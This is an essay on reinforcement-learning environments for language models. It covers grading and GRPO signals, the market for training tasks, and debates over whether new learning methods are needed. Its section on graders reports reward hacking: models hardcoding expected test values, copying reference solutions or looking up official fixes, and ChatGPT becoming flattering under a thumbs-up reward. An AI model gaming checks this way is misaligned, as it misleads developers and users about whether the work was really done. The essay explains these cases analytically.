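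Builders can make the work more realistic by combining copies of several products. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes environments that link the messaging program Slack to a browser and a code editor, so that somebody can ask the model for a change halfway through a job. This removes the assumption, which Yao criticised in benchmarks, that the model works on its own. But one researcher warned Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites on sale are too buggy to be useful.

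### What a group of attempts teaches

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL algorithm, the training program compares several attempts at the same task. The learning signal for each attempt is

(score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model tries the spreadsheet task eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets a signal of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The program raises the probability of the actions in the two successful attempts and lowers it, less strongly, for those in the other six. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have received +2.65, because a rare success is more informative.

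If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the training signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from attempts the developer paid to run. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the probability that the group contains both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Model's success rate on the task | Groups of 8 that give a signal | Groups of 64 that give a signal |
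|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model, as a rule of thumb, to succeed on a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never solves may also contain a mistake that makes it impossible, so its builder may ask another person to solve it without seeing the answer.

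One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model's success rate reaches about 70%. By then the model has less left to learn from the task, and the same computing power may achieve more on a harder one. The formula alone doesn't explain the limit, since nearly every group still gives a signal at 70%.

Verifier's law is therefore incomplete as a guide to training. A task can meet Wei's first four conditions and still teach a model nothing because the model always fails at it. Useful tasks are near the limit of a model's ability. As the model improves, tasks that were too hard become learnable and others become too easy, so developers continually need new ones. They also have to measure the model's success rate on each task before choosing what to train on, which makes evaluation a routine part of training.

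RL's need for an occasional success raises doubt about how much it can add. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 podcast interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, Patel brought up a Tsinghua University paper which found that a model without RL training could answer questions as well as a reasoning model if it had enough tries. RL may therefore only make a model more consistent at what it can already do. Douglas, who worked on scaling up RL, replied that the paper's models had probably received little RL compared with their pretraining, and that Google DeepMind's chess and Go programs had used RL to learn things no human knew. The Go programs had an advantage, though, because nearly every game has a winner, so even a beginner playing against itself gets a signal.

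### Thousands of years of practice

Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, has made the most detailed case for producing far more of them. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), were less impressed than Yao by RL as it stood in 2025. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they argue that models trained on a few narrow kinds of task become unreliable on other kinds. Before GPT-3, developers likewise had to train a language model separately for each use, and much broader pretraining removed that need. The founders expect RL on thousands of varied environments to have the same effect.

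The founders base their estimate of the practice needed on DeepSeek's R1 model, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of nonstop work. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Raising that a thousandfold, to roughly the amount that leading developers were using for pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if everything else stayed in proportion. The founders settle on 10,000 years as an order of magnitude, similar to the total human effort behind Windows Server 2008. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of proportion, since 600 years of tasks would be enough if a model used ten times as much computing power on each hour of human work.

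Writing all these tasks by hand would be impractical, so Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training". A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The original serves as the answer key. An obscure encryption tool of 10,000 lines would be a good early target, because copying it requires careful reading, long concentration and the ability to notice earlier mistakes. They acknowledge that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering work and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that this training would produce a good manager or automate all work.

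Douglas made the bolder claim to Patel that even if research on algorithms stopped, "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided developers had enough of the right data. When Patel asked what data he meant, Douglas imagined pretraining a model on recordings of people's screens, then having it practise long tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as building a website that stays online and that people like. Bricken suggested that developers might have to teach the model every task separately. Douglas replied that even this would be worth the expense because employers pay so much in salaries for such work.

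The condition about data makes this claim hard to test, since a supporter can always blame a failure on missing data. Douglas's forecast is easier to check. He thought an AI that could take over an office worker's job was very likely by 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recordings of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow the automation of work, but that automation will still accelerate.

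### The market for tasks

Developers' spending supports the argument. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller developers such as Cursor also buy environments. Sellers include specialists such as Mechanize and Fleet, and companies such as Surge and Turing that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Many developers also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

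| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supply contract | from $300,000 to over $1 million, often per quarter |

These prices come from Barber and Denain, whose interviewees also said that exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence. 虎嗅网 reported in November 2026 that in China a single record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work sells for around 10,000 yuan.

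The business of hiring professionals to write and grade tasks has grown quickly. Mercor, one company that does this, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $400 million for the half-year. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for such work in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

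Most of this revenue comes from expert data in general, but Mercor is moving into environments. It bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). That same month it was seeking $500 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to Nieva (2026) in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*. The valuation of AfterQuery, a younger competitor, rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

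The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though that figure covers much more than environments. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government could use existing law to stop these sales.

Tasks are clearly not the main input by cost, because computing power is still far more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year of computing would cost almost 40 times the environment budget Anthropic had discussed a year earlier. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the computing serves customers and the environment budget may have grown since.

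Tasks could nevertheless be the bottleneck in training. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the cost of the computing power used on each task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. They argued that saving money on the task would risk wasting this computing power, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

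Prices a few months later were mostly lower than that. The calculation also uses the price customers pay for tokens, which includes the seller's profit. Mechanize benefits if buyers believe good tasks have to be expensive. A high computing bill is a reason to avoid bad tasks, but it doesn't show what a good one should cost. If existing software can supply answer keys for replication training, some good tasks may be cheap.

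Barber and Denain's interviews give more direct evidence of scarcity. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy and that the hard part was managing them and checking their work. Another said this difficulty kept the company from earning more. The skill is close to an evaluator's. One researcher thought the best people for the job were probably those who create benchmarks that others use.

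Chinese buyers have become more careful, according to 虎嗅网. They now calculate the return on each purchase and run ablations, training with and without the new data to see whether it helps. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

### Work that is hard to grade

Many valuable tasks have no reliable grader. Karpathy therefore expects models to improve more slowly at creative and strategic work, which they can learn only by imitation or by generalising from other tasks. Neither method is dependable. An environment builder told Barber and Denain that skill at mathematics, one of the easiest subjects to grade, transfers less well to other abilities than the alternatives do.

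Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows roughly how much work lacks even a test. Only 208 of 923 occupations include a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The true coverage is higher, because Mercor counted only public, unsaturated benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent. Mercor also sells tests, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

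Some fields may lack a test only because nobody has written one. Douglas pointed out that tax work had no equivalent of SWE-bench, though much of it has right answers. He also thought longer tasks can be easier to grade than short ones, since a business, for example, either makes money or doesn't. But such results arrive slowly, which fails Wei's second condition, and they depend partly on luck, which fails the fourth. Douglas accepted that progress in biology will have to wait for cells to grow.

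For open-ended work such as a legal memo, developers increasingly use rubrics. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item, and a second language model scores each attempt against the list. The advertised rates for lawyers and the Chinese suppliers now selling scoring rules show that developers expect rubrics to work, but a purchase is weaker evidence that they do work than a measured improvement would be.

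A rubric has an advantage in group-based training. Suppose four memos earn 70%, 50%, 50% and 30% of the points. The learning signals are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the model can learn even though none of the memos is fully satisfactory. A pass-or-fail grader would have failed all four, and the signal would have been zero.

The same formula can also magnify small errors in marking. If three memos get 50% and the fourth gets 51%, the fourth receives a signal of +1.73, the same as a real success in the spreadsheet example. The extra point may only reflect the marking model's bias toward longer introductions. Rubrics therefore meet Wei's fifth condition but meet the fourth somewhat less well. They work best when the items are concrete, so "cites the clause on early termination" is a much safer item than "argues persuasively".

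### Models that exploit the grader

Even a clear grader can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one of the two successful spreadsheet attempts built the table properly, while the other found the reference solution and copied it. Both receive +1.73, so training makes both behaviours more likely. The copying is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. If copying succeeds more often than building the table, the model will soon mostly copy.

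Douglas described models that searched stored files for the contents of a test and then wrote the expected values into their code. Lambert discussed similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude in a 2025 talk, Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model*. He blamed a reward that was too simple because it checked whether the code passed the tests, which doesn't always mean the code is good. Graders based on people's opinions have this weakness too. After OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, ChatGPT briefly became excessively flattering. Lambert thinks flattery was probably the easiest way to earn the reward.

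The problem continued into 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. In coding tasks, a model may look up the solution online or find the official fix in a later version of the project. Graders can also reject good work, which training then discourages. Well-known tests have such faults too. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI found substantive problems in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it checked.

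Supporters of the task-based view can reply that builders can repair graders. They watch how a model cheats, fix the flaw it exploited and try again, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". This reply is reasonable and fits the claim that good graders are the scarce input. It also suggests that producing the 10,000 years of tasks Mechanize wants would take more work, because somebody has to keep checking the graders as models improve. Builders can repair only the faults they notice, and a more capable model may cheat in ways they don't recognise.

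## The argument that new training methods are still missing

Several prominent researchers agree with Yao that AI does better on tests than at work, but they attribute the gap to how models learn. If models learn poorly from the tasks they already have, as these researchers think, more tasks and better graders will help less than their builders hope. A new evaluation might expose this weakness, but someone would still have to invent a training method that fixes it.

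### Practice that does not generalise

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors and later chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. He set out his view in November 2025 in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*. He was puzzled by coding assistants that fix one bug by creating a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. It was hard to see how the same models could do so well on difficult tests. His explanation amounts to this argument:

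1. Models score very well on hard tests, but their economic effect is far smaller than the scores suggest.
2. Developers have to choose the tasks for RL, and they often take ideas from the tests on which they want a new model to look good.
3. This would do little harm if models generalised well, meaning that practice on one kind of task made them better at others.
4. Models generalise far worse than people.
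5. Developers therefore need a better way for models to learn, because more practice of the same kind won't close the gap.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

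The fourth premise matters most, and an obvious reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them quickly and reliably, which suggests to him that people have a better general method of learning. He treats this as obvious and doesn't measure it. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

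One improvement he expects is wider use of value functions. In the simplest form of RL, the training program waits for the final score and then applies it to every action in the attempt. A value function V estimates the chance of success along the way. If an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ before the task ends, the learning signal is

V(s′) − V(s).

With a value function, a chess player whose chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% after losing a piece gets a signal of −0.3 without having to finish the game. Sutskever suspects that emotions play a similar role in people. He recalled a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. But he thinks value functions only make RL faster, and that the deeper problem is generalisation. He declined to describe his ideas for solving it, so outsiders can't assess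 them.

Sutskever and Yao both believe that tests lead developers in the wrong direction, but a test closer to real work would not satisfy Sutskever, because developers would build training tasks that resemble it and models would improve at those tasks but at little else. Patel suggested that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", who concentrate too much on evaluations. The founders of Mechanize, by contrast, expect models to generalise once they practise in thousands of varied environments. The disagreement is about whether varied RL environments will make models generalise, as varied text did for GPT-3.

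Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks the field is back in an "age of research". New ideas don't always need the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. But Sutskever agreed with Patel that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales.

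### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, author of *The Bitter Lesson*, published their argument in the same month as Yao's essay. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, begin with the limits of what people have written:

1. Imitating people can make a model competent at many things, but it probably can't make the model superhuman at most of them.
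2. Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model.
3. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which gets better as the agent does.
4. Agents should therefore learn mainly from their own experience.

The main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

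Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way outside mathematics, over months or years. Their rewards would also come from the results of their actions instead of an expert's opinion of those actions. An expert reading a cake recipe can reward only what they already recognise as good, but people who eat the cake can report that an odd recipe tastes wonderful.

For a goal such as getting fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest learning at two levels. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, which the agent learns to increase. The user occasionally says whether the results are satisfactory, and the system adjusts the network in response. A little human judgement can then guide a lot of learning. They admit that this doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the user wants. Learning this way would also be slow in many fields. A new drug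 still needs trials, and a sleep habit may take weeks to affect someone's health.

Silver and Sutton complain that language models work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next, which is also Yao's objection to the independence assumption. They disagree with him about which parts of RL matter. Yao thinks the priors from pretraining matter most and the algorithm may matter least. Silver and Sutton think human priors also limit how capable a system can become, and that language models let researchers neglect exploration, value functions and long-term planning. They still believe "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" is already a good enough foundation, so they want better algorithms rather than a complete replacement.

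Later results in mathematics support only part of Silver and Sutton's case. The language models that reached olympiad gold in July 2025 were trained with RL, as the essay recommends. But they started from human text and reasoned in ordinary language, and they scored higher than AlphaProof and its companion system had a year earlier. If human priors limit performance in mathematics, the limit is higher than the essay implied.

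### An assistant that never gets to know the job

Patel reached a similar conclusion from using the models. By June 2025 he had spent more than 100 hours building tools to rewrite podcast transcripts, choose clips and help with essays. These are short tasks with text going in and text coming out, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The bigger problem was that he couldn't teach the models to do better. The argument in Patel (2025) can be stated in four steps:

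1. People are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements.
2. Users can't give a language model feedback that improves it in the same lasting way.
3. Collecting more data about office work wouldn't change this.
4. Models therefore won't replace most office workers until they can learn on the job.

He compared the user's position to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

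Models do learn something within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. A written summary may not preserve these lessons either. Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

Patel therefore rejected Douglas and Bricken's claim that enough data would let existing methods automate office work. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, the technology would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same chance that it would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032.

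The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference between models and people is one of degree. People notice whether something went well and adjust, which is much like RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought fairly simple extra training would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that most useful work was limited by other things. In programming, for example, models in 2025 did worse than a person given three hours, mainly because they became confused or acted poorly as agents.

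Greenblatt also pointed out that a developer can train a model once and use it many times. Suppose a model needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn a skill that a person learns in 100. If the developer runs 100,000 copies, that is six minutes of practice per copy. This makes slow learning practical for a skill that many customers want, such as programming in Python. It helps much less with learning one employer's taste in video clips, because only a few copies will need it and no employer wants to demonstrate it for 10,000 hours.

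### How a model could keep learning

In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new experience without losing what it already knows. The easiest substitute, which Patel found inadequate, is to give the model notes about earlier work without changing its weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, described a more ambitious approach in his reply to Patel. Developers would retrain the model on new material every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from its work. Kokotajlo expected this to be clumsy at first and thought better methods would replace it.

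A system that learns like a person would update its weights as it works. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so changing them to suit one company's code can damage the model's ability to write anything else. A developer can limit the damage by mixing old material into the new training, but this takes more computing power, especially if every customer needs a separate version of the model.

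Sutton is working on this problem with his former student Khurram Javed at their new company, Oak Lab. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that forgetting is "totally curable". The cure would build on continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. This method regularly resets a few of the least useful units in a network so that they can learn something new. The 2024 experiments mainly concerned a different problem, in which networks gradually get worse at learning new tasks as they are trained on one after another. The experiments also used networks far smaller than today's language models, so Sutton's confidence goes well beyond what they showed.

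Sutton and Javed also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. If this is right, even 10,000 years' worth of prepared tasks would leave a model unready for some of what it encounters at work. We can't infer from the hypothesis how often this would matter. An accountant's software changes slowly enough that yearly retraining might be sufficient, but the clients' preferences may change too fast for that.

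### Language and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most critical of the recipe. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to start AMI Labs because he considers large language models a dead end. He repeated his argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argues that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. An agent that acts in the world needs to know what its actions will cause, so LeCun concludes that developers need a world model, a different kind of system that learns physical laws and causes and predicts the results of possible actions.

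LeCun's evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that does new tasks without any training. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why the teenager learns so quickly. LeCun could reply that it makes no difference to an engineer whether the teenager's understanding came from evolution or from childhood, since the car still lacks it. But Sutskever's point does weaken the example as evidence that people learn faster than machines.

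Yao partly agrees with LeCun, since he found that pretraining helped less with games and computer use. But Yao thinks reasoning in language helped overcome this weakness, while LeCun thinks language is the wrong place to start. LeCun's account explains the gap between scores and usefulness best for physical work. It is less convincing for office work, much of which consists of text, code and spreadsheets, and where a failure such as forgetting a client's instructions doesn't come from a poor understanding of the physical world.

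Silver and Sutton want world models too, but for a wider range of uses. A health assistant might use one to predict how recommending that someone join a gym would affect their heart rate, sleep and next conversation. They also think an agent could combine such predictions with a language model's reasoning.

### When a test is enough

Some of these complaints call for a new test and others for a new method. Yao's example of the engineer who gets to know Google's code calls for both. In the test he wants, models would attempt 500 tasks in order and keep their memories. If no current model improved along the way, the test would reveal a weakness, but researchers would still need a new method to fix it. If researchers had already invented a model that improves with experience, they would still need the new test, because ordinary benchmarks erase the model's memory before each task and may rank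 it below a model that never learns.

Patel could see without a benchmark that his assistants didn't learn, just as anyone can see that a car still needs a driver. Researchers need a benchmark to find out which of several possible remedies works best. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, since people do this very fast. That score could compare methods for learning from little experience. It would be a poorer guide to whether an assistant understands an employer after six months, and testing that directly may take the full six months.

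Yao's essay is compatible with this argument, because he wants new tests to force researchers to invent methods beyond the recipe. He and the critics differ mainly over what to do first. Yao would remove an unrealistic assumption from existing tests and see where the recipe fails, whereas Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun believe they already know where it fails and are working on replacements.

### The new laboratories

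Investors have given these researchers billions of dollars to look for new training methods. Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for AMI Labs in June 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded in London, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026. 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026) calls this a European record for a first funding round.

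*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Four of the six people it added as "cofounders" in September came from DeepMind. The company has also arranged to use Google Cloud's processors to build what it calls "superlearners". *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM".

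These three sums come to $5.1 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever argued that the comparison is misleading because large developers spend much of their money on serving customers and building product features. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, excluding the cost of serving customers. The new companies can afford to test an idea, but probably not to compete for long at the largest scale. Their funding shows that investors think the ideas are worth betting on, but it is little evidence of whether the ideas work.

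In a study released on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This is evidence against the idea that size alone produces understanding, but it is weaker evidence for a new training method, since the quality of the data may partly explain the result. A better internal picture of the world also has to lead to better actions before it can help a robot or an office worker.

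### Progress without a break

The simplest reply to all four arguments is that general models have kept improving. Developers have continued with pretraining and RL, and the resulting models have progressed from olympiad problems to famous open problems in mathematics. This progress didn't require the kind of world model LeCun proposes or an agent that learns throughout its life.

Whether this counts as unbroken progress depends on whether the move from pretraining to RL was a break. Sutskever sees it as a change from one kind of scaling to another. Somebody who regards reasoning models as a new method could say that the critics were right in 2023 and that the field then supplied what was missing. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists new paradigms as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination among agents,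 and AI that improves itself. On that view, a new method could speed up progress even if progress doesn't depend on it.

Sutskever's own position is also hard to refute with rising benchmark scores. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. A model that learned an unfamiliar job from a few months of ordinary feedback would be much stronger evidence against that claim than higher scores.

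Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, challenged the optimists by arguing that if AI will soon learn the way people do, then training it on results that a computer can check is "doomed". An AI that could learn any job wouldn't need a practice environment built for each one. But a developer might sensibly buy environments as insurance, or use them to train a model that helps invent an AI that learns this way.

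### Patel's change of mind

Patel now expects something like the second of these. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had since come to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

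AI's success in mathematics persuaded Patel because it showed how far a model can get on well-defined problems by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks this approach suits AI research even better, because mathematicians value new concepts, while AI developers mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can measure. Douglas told him that researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas they already had. Patel also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that using AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

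Patel hasn't changed his mind about what the models lack. In a follow-up eleven days later, he said that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". He now thinks AI will help find the missing methods, and that a single year could bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to him in 2025. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as people do by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI that programs better than any person would speed up the research needed to get there.

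The new argument depends on whether researchers can define what they want. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building general AI consists of turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that a better learning method tends to help everywhere, as the Transformer did. This is a good answer for methods that improve learning in general, but a weaker one for learning on the job, where an automated researcher would need a quick and reliable way to tell whether an assistant has understood its employer. Without one, automated research could keep improving the abilities that developers know how to measure and still not produce an assistant that can replace Patel's human editors.

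## How quickly new benchmarks fall to existing methods

Sutskever and LeCun expect Yao's recipe to stop working somewhere. Yao's first premise is that it already works on many kinds of task, and his third is that it solves each new benchmark sooner. Benchmarks designed to be too hard for current models are a good place to look for the limit. Their scores show whether a general model can pass a test without a system built for it, but are much weaker evidence of whether developers had to invent a new training method to make that model.

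### Five benchmarks built to be hard

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many subjects. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being changed and has to work out the rule. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material it has just received, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

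| Benchmark | Launch | Best general model at launch | Later score | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 40.3% (December 2025) | general models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.3% | 48.4% (February 2026) | general models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (February 2026) | general models that reason at length |
| CL-bench | February 2026 | 23.7% | 20.5% (June 2026, another model) | no gain |
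| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 62.7%, or 99.9% with more memory (late 2026) | a general model, helped by its harness |

OpenAI reported the later FrontierMath score, which is for GPT-5.2 on the three easiest of the benchmark's four tiers. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, so its own scores on it are somewhat less convincing. The other two scores from before March 2026 are for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Stronger models have appeared since, so the older figures are best treated as lower limits on current performance.

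Low scores at launch exaggerate the later gains. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that several leading models had failed, so those models were bound to do badly. They thought a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the record was still 48.4% in mid-February, compared with around 90% for human experts in their own fields. The forecast was slightly too optimistic, but a sixfold rise in 13 months is still very fast.

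The history of ARC-AGI gives less support to the idea that existing methods are enough. The first version appeared in 2019, and larger and larger pretrained models made little progress on it for about five years. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, and models without such reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. These results are consistent with Yao's premise, because he counts reasoning and RL as part of the recipe, but they also show that scale alone was not enough.

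### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test Patel proposed for learning from little experience. A player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. In a preview before launch, a small network built for these games scored about 13%, while the best language-model agent scored less than 1%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that general models still had almost no success around the start of June, when Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%.

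GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote itself unusually precise and compact notes, recording objects, rules and plans in an improvised algebraic shorthand. These notes are a kind of world model, though they are symbolic and describe a small, predictable world. They weaken the claim that a language model can't form a world model at all, but have little bearing on LeCun's argument about the physical world.

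The score depended heavily on the harness. Under the standard conditions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress older material, the score at maximum reasoning effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to about $17,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with these features. Changing the model's memory affected the score more than any change in reasoning effort, which fits Yao's complaint about tests that erase memory.

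The organisers had also expected models to need far more trial and error than people, but with the memory features Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It was no cheaper than human participants, who received roughly $13 per game. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Outside developers had made some progress by building a more elaborate harness around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 system called Tycho, in which a general model can request a working simulation of the game, test it against what has happened in play and use it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public games, but developers can study those games while designing a harness, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's score on games that are not public.

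### How METR measures the length of tasks

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare across tests. METR avoids this problem by measuring each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its best-known measurements use 228 automatically scored software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts the task several times.

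For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls with the logarithm of the task's length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

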